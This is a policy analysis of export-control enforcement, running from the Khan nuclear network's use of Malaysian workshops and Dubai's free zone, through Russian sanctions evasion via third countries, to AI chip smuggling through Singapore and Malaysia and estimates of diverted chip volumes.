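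According to Dunne's *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (2012), the UAE attracted the network because it was stable, had excellent ports, traded heavily with Iran and had no law on strategic goods before 2007. In the Jebel Ali Free Zone, which opened in 1985, foreigners could own a company outright and pay no import duty on goods for re-export. Customs officers therefore had no revenue reason to inspect those goods and no list of forbidden goods to check them against.

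The paperwork did little to expose the network. The Malaysian exporter had a real customer in Dubai, but that customer was not the end user. Elsewhere the network forged documents. Fitzpatrick describes how two members in South Africa altered an innocent company's old order forms to buy German equipment for Pakistan's enrichment plants. They then sent the equipment on to Dubai. Buyers also ordered unfinished products, which export controls did not always cover.

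Even an inspector who opened the boxes might have learned little. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute. The experts struggled to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, because similar parts had many other industrial uses, and they needed to know about the network to interpret what they saw.

Weak laws in Malaysia and the UAE only partly explain how the Khan network operated. The Malaysian police pointed out that most of the middlemen came from Europe, where governments had nuclear export controls. Dunne notes that few states had comprehensive strategic trade laws before 2004. Malaysia and the UAE were not unusual in lacking them, but their workshops and ports made this gap unusually useful to the network.

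### Malaysia's defence

SCOPE's workers told reporters they thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry, according to the Taipei Times (2004). The police accepted this and concluded that Tahir and Tinner had misled the company. The prime minister, Abdullah Badawi, called the parts "generic" and said he had ordered an investigation "without fear or favour", Dawn reported. His son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. The police cleared SCOPE, which later closed, according to the Taipei Times (2008). Malaysia held Tahir without trial under its Internal Security Act from 2004 to 2008.

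Tinner's behaviour is probably the best evidence in the company's favour, since he would have had less need to hide the drawings from people who knew what they were for, but it is not conclusive because removing them also protected him from investigators. Lieggi and Sabatini write in *Malaysia’s Export Control Law* that a different Malaysian company supplied aluminium rotors for 200 P-1 centrifuges. The police statement does not mention that company.

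The police also argued that nobody had broken the law. Malaysia's atomic energy act did not cover such components, and Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol, which gives International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors wider access and requires more reporting. The police were wrong to claim that the Non-Proliferation Treaty applied only to nuclear materials, because Article III also restricts exports of equipment specially designed to produce material for weapons. But Malaysia had no domestic law to enforce that restriction against SCOPE.

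### A duty to legislate

On 28 April 2004, less than seven months after the seizure, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It obliged every state to establish and enforce controls over materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, including controls on export, transit and transshipment. Governments that had not joined a suppliers' group now also had a duty to police their own traders.

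The Council did not write a common list of controlled goods or appoint anyone to inspect the results. Three years later, Fitzpatrick (2007) told the US Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* that follow-through had been "feeble, to the point of negligence". In its first report to the UN committee, Malaysia stated that its export rules existed mainly for economic reasons and that it needed no help. Lieggi and Sabatini write that many governments in Southeast Asia called the resolution an unfunded mandate.

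The resolution nevertheless changed what outsiders could reasonably ask for, as a dispute in the UAE illustrates. In 2006, Dunne reports, American officials pressed the UAE to inspect a container in transit to Iran, which they suspected held American aluminium sheeting with possible military uses. The metal was not on any international control list, and the Emirati authorities said they had no legal grounds for a search. They offered to help American ships intercept the cargo in the Gulf, and advised Washington to get a Security Council resolution that would justify taking such containers off ships. That December the Council required all states to keep listed nuclear and missile goods from Iran.

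In their answer, the Emiratis distinguished between a UN obligation and an American preference. This may have been partly an excuse, given Dubai's profitable trade with Iran, but Malaysia's police made a similar distinction when they promised to cooperate through the IAEA and rejected "a unilateral approach". No Security Council resolution requires states to control AI chips, so a government can still refuse an American request on these grounds.

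### The UAE's law of 2007

The UAE told the UN in December 2004 that it expected to finish a draft export law very soon, but the law took almost three more years. In February 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed a category called "Destinations of Diversion Concern" for countries that would face extra licence requirements. The proposal named no country, but it was plainly aimed at the UAE, and Dunne reports that observers widely saw it as the tipping point. The UAE's president issued the export law, Federal Law No. 13, that August, nearly four years after the BBC China seizure.

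The law covered exports, re-exports, transit and transshipment of strategic goods. An American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Successful US* reports that Emirati officials had modelled this part on Singapore's law because both countries were regional trading hubs. The Emirati law referred to an annexed table of controlled goods, but there was no table. In April 2009 the government set up a committee to issue licences. In March 2012 Dunne found that the government had still not published a control list or adopted the regulations needed to apply the law fully.

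The authorities could also stop shipments by cancelling visas, withdrawing business licences or using money-laundering laws. In September 2008 the Emirati ambassador in Washington listed six interceptions of goods on Iran-bound ships since June, and in 2009 the UAE seized North Korean arms on their way to Iran.

Dunne found that the UAE government had used financial law to close 41 bank accounts, although newspapers reported in 2010 that it had shut more than 40 firms that dealt in sensitive goods. The UAE Embassy's *Export Control & Combating Terrorist Financing* credits the 2007 law with the closure of dozens of companies, a claim that should be treated with caution.

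Emirati officials also continued to enforce American export controls selectively. They normally detained and returned goods shipped directly from the United States in breach of those controls. But like several large European states, they usually let the same goods pass if they came through a third country.

The UAE remained a leakage point for at least a decade after it passed the law. The Wisconsin Project's list of diversion cases runs to 2017 and includes a Dubai company's part in a scheme to send more than 105,000 components to Iran between 2007 and 2011. Most of the cases are based on American prosecutions and sanctions, so they are better evidence of what US authorities detected than of how much got through.

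### Reactors without enrichment

In April 2008 the UAE published a plan for nuclear power. Dunne considers the plan the main reason for the country's later progress on export controls, because foreign suppliers would worry about goods passing from Emirati reactor projects to nearby weapons programmes.

American law requires a formal agreement before any significant nuclear trade with another country. The agreement with the UAE entered into force on 17 December 2009, and the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* sets out its unusual terms. The UAE undertook not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which separates plutonium. No earlier American agreement contained such a ban. If the UAE breaks this promise, the United States can end cooperation and demand the return of nuclear material and equipment. The UAE also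 had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before receiving American nuclear exports, and the protocol took effect there in December 2010.

In return, the UAE gained access to American nuclear equipment, training and expertise. The United States also promised not to give better terms to any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If it does, the UAE can ask for talks on amending its own agreement. In late 2009, the UAE chose a South Korean company as the main contractor for four reactors.

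The UAE gave up little that it was using, since it had no enrichment plant and could buy fuel abroad. But the promise is legally binding and IAEA inspectors can check it, so it is much closer to an agreed limit than the rules Washington pressed the UAE to adopt in 2007. The UAE now receives American AI chips on similar terms, accepting restrictions in exchange for access.

The agreement did less to stop leakage. Some members of Congress wanted to withhold it until the president certified that the UAE had strengthened its export controls and reduced illicit trade with Iran. It took effect without that condition, while the 2007 law still had no implementing regulations. The United States had used its best inducement to prevent enrichment, which the UAE was not attempting, and left the existing smuggling to slower diplomacy.

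### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

As Dubai tightened its controls, some of the traffic moved to Malaysia, which was less regulated. Lieggi and Sabatini report that Iranian buyers in particular began to use Malaysian ports, and that the United States charged, convicted or sentenced people in at least six cases of technology transfers through the country after August 2008.

Malaysia began work on an export-control law in 2005, according to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*. Parliament passed it in April 2010, just before Prime Minister Najib Razak attended a nuclear security summit in Washington. Najib wanted warmer relations with the United States, and American experts had helped draft the law. It took effect on 1 January 2011, more than seven years after the seizure at Taranto.

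The Malaysian government's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) required a permit to export, tranship or bring in transit any item on an official list. An exporter who shipped a listed item without a permit faced at least five years in prison, a fine of at least 5 million ringgit, or both, even if they did not know this was unlawful. SCOPE's defence would therefore not have protected it if its parts had been on the list.

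Section 12 is a "catch-all" clause for unlisted goods. It applies if the authorities tell an exporter that an item may be used for a "restricted activity", or if the exporter knows or has reason to believe this. The exporter must then give at least 30 days' notice, and the authorities decide whether the export may proceed. Restricted activities are those that support weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, and dealings with people engaged in those activities. Malaysia invoked this clause for AI chips in 2025. The penalties for breaching it are now maximums, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* lists as 10 years in prison and 10 million ringgit for an individual who acts knowingly.

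A catch-all clause works only if someone suspects that the goods are meant for weapons. If SCOPE's managers believed they were making oil-industry parts, section 12 would not have required them to do anything until an official warned them. The CIA and MI6 brought their information to Kuala Lumpur more than a month after the ship was searched.

Officials have since used the clause at least once against a suspect vessel. *Malaysia's Regulatory Updates* (Abd Aziz, 2024), a presentation by the country's deputy strategic trade controller, describes an operation against the Safir Kish 4, a 52-metre crew boat. The operation began with shared intelligence and ended in a search.

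By her figures, Malaysia approved 1,449 permits under the Act in 2011 and 2,997 in 2023. Of the 2023 permits, 2,965 were for exports, 29 for transshipment and 3 for transit. The transshipment and transit figures are very low for a country with some of the world's busiest transshipment ports. Perhaps few listed goods pass through, but it seems at least as likely that many carriers and traders do not declare them. The permits mainly record companies that chose to apply, which Khan's intermediaries would have had strong reasons not to do.

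*Regulatory Updates* (2025), from Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI), lists remaining difficulties, including coordination between agencies, the use of customs data and the loss of expertise when officials rotate to other jobs. The ministry planned to bring an amended Act into force in 2026 but had not set a date as of November 2025.

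## Chips for Russia through third countries after 2022

Malaysia's permit figures cover only the traders who applied. Economists estimate what other traders ship by comparing different countries' trade records, and their work on Russia is especially detailed. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and their partners stopped selling Russia arms, advanced electronics, industrial machinery and many other goods, and Singapore also imposed controls. China, India, Turkey, the UAE, Malaysia and Russia's neighbours in Central Asia and the Caucasus did not join the sanctions.

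### The common high priority list

The EU's bans alone affected more than 2,000 product categories, from engines to ski suits. To focus on what Russia needs for weapons, the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan drew up a "common high priority list" of 50 types of goods. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a report for the Kyiv School of Economics, describes the list's six tiers. Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits for guided weapons, which Russia does not make itself. Tier 2 covers wireless, satellite-navigation and some other electronic parts. Tier 3.A covers further electronics, and Tier 3.B covers bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components. Tier 4.A covers equipment for making and testing electronics, and Tier 4.B covers computer-controlled machine tools.

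The school had already examined almost 2,800 foreign components from destroyed or captured Russian equipment. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024) gives its estimate that Russia imported more than $22 billion of components critical to its military industry in the first ten months of 2023.

### Mirror data

Russia stopped publishing detailed customs statistics in 2022, so researchers often rely on "mirror" data, the records that its trading partners keep of the same trade. They look for exports to a neighbouring country that suddenly rise above their pre-war level, especially exports of goods that Russia can no longer buy directly. They then check that country's reported imports and its reported re-exports to Russia.

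An importing country normally records about as much trade as the exporter does, or slightly more because its figures include freight and insurance. For one category of vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded imports equal to 89 to 110 per cent of what the EU and Britain reported sending them between 2017 and 2021, but only 30 per cent in 2022. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) concludes that about two-thirds of the parts went missing on the way, presumably in Russia, which European goods can cross to reach both countries.

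This method misses smuggling, and a customs code covers a class of chips rather than a particular model. The UAE publishes no product-level figures, and Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Any government under American pressure also has a reason to understate its sales to Russia. KSE Institute (2026), the research centre of the Kyiv School of Economics, adds that public data cannot separate Chinese-made goods from Western goods that pass through China.

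A rise in imports is also weak evidence on its own. JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* reports that the UAE's imports of European and American goods grew by $35.6 billion in the first two years of the war, but that total covers all kinds of goods, and Dubai re-exports to many countries besides Russia.

### How much got through

Chupilkin and colleagues studied monthly EU and British exports from January 2017 to December 2023. They compared banned goods with other goods, the period before the bans with the period after, and exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan with exports to the rest of the world. This removes the effects of changes such as a general boom in Kyrgyz demand or a worldwide shortage of one product. Exports of banned goods to the three countries rose 25 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods, and traders set up the new routes in only two to four months.

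About half of the additional exports never appeared in the import records of their stated destination. Even so, a later version of the study, *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), estimated that rerouting through third countries offset less than 10 per cent of the sanctions' impact. For more than 450 product lines, however, it replaced over half of the lost direct sales.

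Larger trading centres handled more of the traffic. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian customs records that include trademarks to track Western brands wherever the goods were made. Before the war, Russia bought one American brand of electronics almost entirely through a trading company in Ireland. After March 2022 it arrived mainly through Hong Kong, the UAE, Turkey, China, Serbia and Uzbekistan. By 2023 traders in neutral countries had replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods. Russian buyers replaced a further 23 per cent of the lost trade in dual-use goods, and 39 per cent in industrial goods, by switching to brands from neutral countries.

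*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) matched Russian customs data with the export bans of 35 countries. Imports of a product from countries that had banned its sale fell by 62 per cent relative to other imports. Imports of banned products from ten jurisdictions friendlier to Russia, including China, Turkey, the UAE and Hong Kong, rose by about 150 per cent. Nearly all of that increase was in goods made elsewhere, mostly in the sanctioning countries. Russia's total imports of banned products fell by 27 per cent, so rerouting and substitution made up for roughly half of the loss. Imports of critical components for weapons, however, did not fall. Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports lost about 14 per cent of their revenue.

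Studies agree less about the priority list as a whole. Risinger and colleagues found that the value of Russia's imports of listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) calculates that by 2023 neutral suppliers had fully replaced the lost imports for about 70 per cent of the listed products. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) puts imports of battlefield goods close to their pre-invasion level.

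The methods explain some of this, since a count of products gives a minor component the same weight as a major one. Missing data probably explain more. Risinger and colleagues compared mirror data, which come from Russia's trading partners, with Russian records of individual transactions. They found that the partners had reported substantially less trade, and that China and Hong Kong were two important sources of the discrepancy. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than the study's headline figure.

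### Different routes

China now supplies about three-quarters of the listed goods that trading partners report selling to Russia, up from 25–30 per cent before the war. Other places matter for particular products or periods.

**Hong Kong** became the largest source of tier 1 chips, many of which are probably Western. Its sales have not replaced those of the Netherlands, which sold Russia about $20 million of these chips a month in 2021. Dutch sales jumped to $63 million that December, apparently because Russia had begun to stockpile.

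**Turkey** sold Russia more than three times as much of the banned goods in 2023 as in 2021, according to Emlinger and Lefebvre. They found that it was re-exporting some products, such as moulds for rubber and plastics, from sanctioning countries.

**The UAE** supplied about 5 per cent of the listed goods in 2023, according to the Kyiv school's estimate. Nobody can track that share closely without Emirati statistics.

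In **Central Asia and the Caucasus**, Russia has open customs borders with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, its partners in the Eurasian Economic Union. But the Kyiv researchers found little evidence that listed goods were diverted through the union on a large scale, except in some categories such as network equipment. The Caspian Post's *How Russia Uses the South Caucasus to Circumvent Sanctions* reports that the traffic through Armenia almost stopped in 2025 as the country drew closer to the United States. *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade*, also from The Caspian Post, reports that flows of some listed goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased that year.

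**India's** exports of tier 3.A goods to Russia surged briefly in 2024. They averaged between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023, then reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, when only China sent more. In October, Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had sold Russia servers containing advanced AI chips, which had come to India from Malaysia. The trade statistics do not separate such servers from ordinary ones, so they do not show how much of the surge was AI hardware.

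Malaysia's direct sales were mainly tier 3.B mechanical and optical parts. They peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025. The cause of the drop is unclear, and Malaysia reports its trade data late.

### Pressure on banks and traders

In June 2022 two US agencies asked banks to watch for nearly two dozen warning signs of export-control evasion, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Efforts to Evade Russia Export Controls Highlighted in New Report*. Executive Order 14114 of December 2023 went further by authorising secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled transactions for Russia's military industry. A bank under such sanctions can lose its access to the dollar, even if the transactions were legal in its own country.

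In July 2024 the US deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly sent a warning letter to the Indian Banks' Association. By September India's monthly sales of tier 3.A goods had fallen from $137 million to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the threat of secondary sanctions, and to a lesser extent to Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade. The timing is consistent with the sanctions explanation, although sales were still rising in the month after the letter.

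Evidence from many products supports the idea that bank checks limit rerouting. Chupilkin and colleagues found much less rerouting of goods that usually travel under a letter of credit than of other goods. A letter of credit is a payment guarantee that requires banks in both countries to check the customer. They also found that in the months after the EU's February 2023 ban on sending dual-use goods through Russia to other countries, the "lost" trade in dual-use goods declined relative to the trade in other goods but did not stop.

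China is harder to pressure. It sent Russia $1.9 billion of listed goods in the first half of 2025, only about 7 per cent less than a year earlier, according to OSW, a Polish research centre. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that China's total exports to Russia, including ordinary consumer goods, rose by more than 20 per cent in the first half of 2026.

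### What Russia paid

Even when Russia could replace the goods, it often paid more. BOFIT found that the price Russia paid for controlled goods from China rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that the same goods cost China's other customers only 9 per cent more. *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) instead describes the 9 per cent as the rise in prices other countries charged Russia. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) shows a larger gap for listed goods alone.

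| What the researchers compared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| China's prices to Russia and to other customers, listed goods, 2025 | About 300% higher for Russia | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| Prices Russia paid all suppliers and world prices, listed goods | Less than 50% higher for most of the war | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| Russian import prices before and after the invasion, listed goods | Up 122% | Emlinger and Lefebvre |
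| Western and neutral brands of the same product | Western brands rose about 25 percentage points more | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Exports from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to Russia | Up about 70% | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Banned and other products, all suppliers | No additional rise for banned products | Egorov and colleagues |

Most of these prices are total value divided by quantity or weight, so they also change when buyers choose better or worse models. Egorov and colleagues suggest that a switch to lower-quality goods may explain why they found no additional rise.

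Price increases can also make trade figures in dollars misleading. The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 per cent between 2021 and 2024, but the quantity fell by 13 per cent, so Russia was paying twice as much per bearing.

Chinese sellers' mark-up doubled in 2023 as Russia came to depend on them, and it did not jump after the American order that December. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that transport and insurance added only 3 per cent on average to the cost of Russia's imports, and they attribute most of the overall price rise to suppliers' profit margins. The controls therefore made Russia's imports more expensive, but also gave traders in third countries a stronger reason to sell to Russia.

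### The argument with third countries

India, Turkey, the UAE and Malaysia generally hold that they are bound only by sanctions from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Haishi Li, Zhi Li and colleagues (2024) argue that developing countries have little incentive to comply with sanctions that restrict the trade on which their growth depends. In 2022, the additional exports from advanced economies to two small economies, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, were equivalent to 8 to 11 per cent of those countries' GDP. Much of this trade passed through only on paper, but transport and brokerage fees still brought in income.

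The sanctioning governments have usually asked neutral countries only to refrain from re-exporting the sanctioning countries' products to Russia. Neutral countries could still sell Russia their own. Austria had accepted a similar distinction in its dealings with CoCom. The United States also claims legal authority over re-exports of American technology, and its threats to banks could work even if the banks' governments did not agree.

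Third countries can answer that the sanctioning states do not always control their own companies. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* identifies EU exporters, especially in Germany and Italy, as the main source of the suspicious shipments to Central Asia and the Caucasus. The EU also makes exceptions for its own companies. In July 2026, at Greece's request, it let them keep transhipping Russian liquefied gas to other countries for another year, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026).

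### From Russian components to AI chips

Most of the electronics Russia needed were cheap and common, and many distributors sold them. AI servers, by contrast, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, few companies make them, and each has a serial number. An inspector can ask a Malaysian buyer to show a particular server, and officials investigating AI chip shipments in Malaysia and Singapore have reason to do so. Nobody can check millions of small components this way.

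The smaller number of AI chips involved also helps smugglers. Risinger and colleagues contrast the dummy servers smugglers have used to disguise shipments of AI chips to China with the more ordinary trade that supplies Russia's war. Russia needs a constant flow of parts, so even partial enforcement hurts it. But an AI developer can use the same chips for years, and a few successful shipments may be enough for a useful cluster.

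Mirror data would be less helpful for detecting shipments to China, which lawfully imports so many electronics that a few thousand smuggled servers would hardly change the totals. China can make some AI chips itself, but it has fewer outside alternatives than Russia, which could turn to Chinese suppliers.

Pressure on banks could also work for AI chips, at least where the seller depends on dollars. A bank in India or Malaysia can question a payment of several million dollars for servers, but it will find it harder to recognise when a Chinese company is renting the same machines, because the payments may look like any other cloud computing bill.

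## Malaysia and Singapore: shipments of AI chips

Anyone smuggling AI servers into China needs a transit point where a shipment of them looks ordinary, and Singapore and Malaysia together provide one. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia conceded to a US Senate committee in December 2026 that computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China. He denied that Nvidia's direct partners were responsible.

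### Why the route runs here

Companies with offices in Singapore often order Nvidia products for delivery elsewhere. In February 2025 a Singaporean trade minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that products physically delivered to the country accounted for less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The rest of what Nvidia billed to Singapore was delivered to other places. High billings to Singapore in Nvidia's accounts are therefore poor evidence of smuggling, but this practice also means that suppliers are used to customers who pay in one country and take delivery in another.

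Malaysia has free zones much like Dubai's Jebel Ali. Traders can combine and redirect shipments there without the goods formally entering the country.

Malaysia also has a fast-growing data-centre sector, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that data centres made up 0.4 per cent of approved investment in 2021 and 43.9 per cent in the first half of 2026. Their capacity is about 1.4 gigawatts, enough to run several hundred thousand AI chips even if much of it serves ordinary computing, so a delivery of a hundred servers is unremarkable.

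The Malaysian government collects little information when AI servers arrive. It does not require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to disclose their end users. Officials may have no government record to start from if they later want to know whether a server is still in the country.

### Singapore's prosecutions

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip-off about servers sent to Malaysia. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any country. Investigators found that servers made by the American companies Dell and Super Micro, probably containing chips under US export controls, had gone to firms in Singapore and then to Malaysia, which may not have been their final destination.

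In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, and *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) sets out the allegations. Between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li Ming, who controlled a separate company, allegedly told Super Micro that his firm would keep the servers and lease them out. The transactions came to $390 million, according to a Reuters report cited in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

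Prosecutors have since charged Aperia's chief financial officer, in April 2026, and four companies, in July. Police seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. On 13 November 2026, a fifth person faced 41 charges over 41 transactions in which two companies he helped to run allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were proceeds of fraud. By then, five people and six companies had appeared in court or faced charges, and the case was still unresolved.

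Fraud is a convenient charge for Singapore. The alleged victims are the suppliers, so a court does not have to decide whether American export controls bind a Singaporean company. The government can protect the country's reputation as a place to do business without presenting itself as an enforcer of American policy towards China. But a conviction would establish only that the buyers lied to their suppliers, not necessarily where the servers went. Prosecutors also could not use the charge against a buyer who told the truth when buying the servers and sold them a year later.

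Singapore's authorities also complained, on 12 November 2026, that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during the 2025 investigation, which covered other companies as well. They had asked for information about Super Micro. American prosecutors have since brought their own case against Super Micro employees, and may have been reluctant to share evidence while they prepared it. Even so, Washington can hardly expect third countries to trace its chips if it withholds what it knows about the sellers.

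### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced that high-performance American AI chips would need a permit to leave the country or pass through it. The legal basis was a directive under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the catch-all clause that Malaysia adopted after the Khan affair.

The directive takes its definition of an advanced chip largely from the American regulations, including the thresholds for processing performance, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. An exporter first checks whether a product meets those thresholds. If it does, and might be used for a "restricted activity", the exporter sends the ministry an assessment form at least 30 days before shipment. Officials then tell the exporter by email whether it must apply for a permit. The application must include the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export licence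 from the country where the chips originated.

Malaysia's permit for American chips depends on an American licence, an arrangement much like Austria's during the Cold War. The ministry's announcement referred to American chips, but the directive covers advanced AI chips from any country, so China could in principle ask for the same protection for its own chips.

The weakness is that "restricted activity" in the Act covers only activity related to weapons of mass destruction. The ministry has described the permit as compulsory for anyone who exports these chips. Rahmat Lim & Partners read the directive more narrowly, as not requiring notice from an exporter who neither knows nor has reason to suspect a link to such weapons. Baker McKenzie questioned how closely the ministry would examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI applications. The American controls restrict those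 sales whether or not anyone intends to build a weapon.

This supports the complaint that permits depend on what exporters choose to declare. The exporter describes the goods, judges how the customer will use them and decides whether to contact the ministry. A smuggler can therefore declare AI chips as "computer parts" and never ask for a ruling, though a company with a compliance department probably will ask.

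Officials can trigger the duty to give notice by warning an exporter, but they can warn only exporters they know about. Breaking the rule unknowingly is still an offence, and a company can be fined up to 10 million ringgit, or double that if it acted knowingly. These penalties do not apply if the exporter had no duty to give notice.

A simpler remedy may be to add all advanced AI chips to Malaysia's main list of strategic items. Goods on that list need a permit whatever their intended use, so the exporter's opinion of the customer would no longer matter. The ministry had last updated the list on 2 June 2025, six weeks before it issued the directive.

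### The airport seizure

On 5 June 2026, customs officers in the free zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in a consignment described in its paperwork as computer components. The customs department announced the seizure three weeks later and valued the goods at 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), including duties and taxes, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

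The servers had come by air from one Asian country and were due to go to another. The department named neither country, though China is the obvious guess for the destination. It also did not identify the chipmaker or the people behind the shipment. It said a syndicate was using Malaysia to avoid restrictions that would have applied on a direct route.

The Next Web took the seizure as a demonstration that Malaysia's controls were effective. It is good evidence that customs officers can find AI servers in a free zone, whereas Dubai's officers failed to find Khan's centrifuge parts. It is weaker evidence that the permit rule works. Falsely describing cargo is normally a customs offence anyway, so officers could probably have stopped these servers before July 2025. A shipment with accurate paperwork and a plausible commercial buyer would be a better test of the permit rule.

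### Nine days in November

Malaysia's position shifted quickly in November 2026, after a scandal over Huang's links to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Two days later he said he could not see what law the government would use to investigate a company that bought chips for its own data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

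On 13 November his ministry stressed that it had not cleared the company, and said it was checking with Customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia. The home minister then disclosed that police had been investigating the American allegations of diversion since April 2025. MITI led the inquiry, which also involved the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and Customs. The home minister mentioned no charges, and AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the police had found any evidence.

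The United States tightened its own controls that month. Johari told data-centre operators to comply and said the ministry would notify 117 approved projects once it officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). On 19 November his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review past shipments under its own law. The review would cover chips routed through Malaysia as well as those imported, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

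In addition to the retrospective review, the government is considering a law to monitor data centres. Johari wants companies applying to build a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI processors they will bring in. He said the aim was to ensure that chips under American restrictions stayed in Malaysia for domestic use.

Such a register would fill the largest gap in the present system, because inspectors could compare the number of chips imported with the number installed. It would have to include data centres already running, and it would need regular updates, since a centre can replace or sell its machines after approval. Inspectors checking an agreed limit on AI computing could use the same register.

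Counting installed machines would not always show whether chips had been diverted. Huang testified that Nvidia staff found no evidence of diversion when they visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, but that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let them look at some boxes of uninstalled chips.

### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Researchers extrapolate from court cases, news reports and the Chinese resale market, and often convert the results into "H100-equivalents", a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

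CNAS modelled two routes for 2024: shell companies that buy modest quantities of chips from resellers, and cloud companies that order large quantities from manufacturers and pass some on. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the sellers' figures unreliable.

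In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a broader estimate, *Diversion and resale*. It calculated the total in two ways. The diversion estimate added up alleged cases, allowed for false accusations and scaled up for undetected cases. The resale estimate multiplied the probable number of Chinese dealers by the probable volume each one sold. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion.

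| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion only | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale only | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
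| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch's combined median would amount to about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimates are similar, but they do not independently confirm one another, because Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. Epoch's diversion figure also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is uncovered. Its central assumption is about 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share were 80 per cent, the total would be far smaller.

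None of these estimates is broken down by transit country. Epoch's list of alleged cases is the best available starting point, and it totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Singapore prosecutions of Aperia and Li account for about 15,600 of these, or 5 to 6 per cent. Megaspeed would add about 111,000, bringing the share to 45 per cent. But the 111,000 figure comes from a gap between Megaspeed's reported imports and the machines Nvidia counted at its sites, and nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China.

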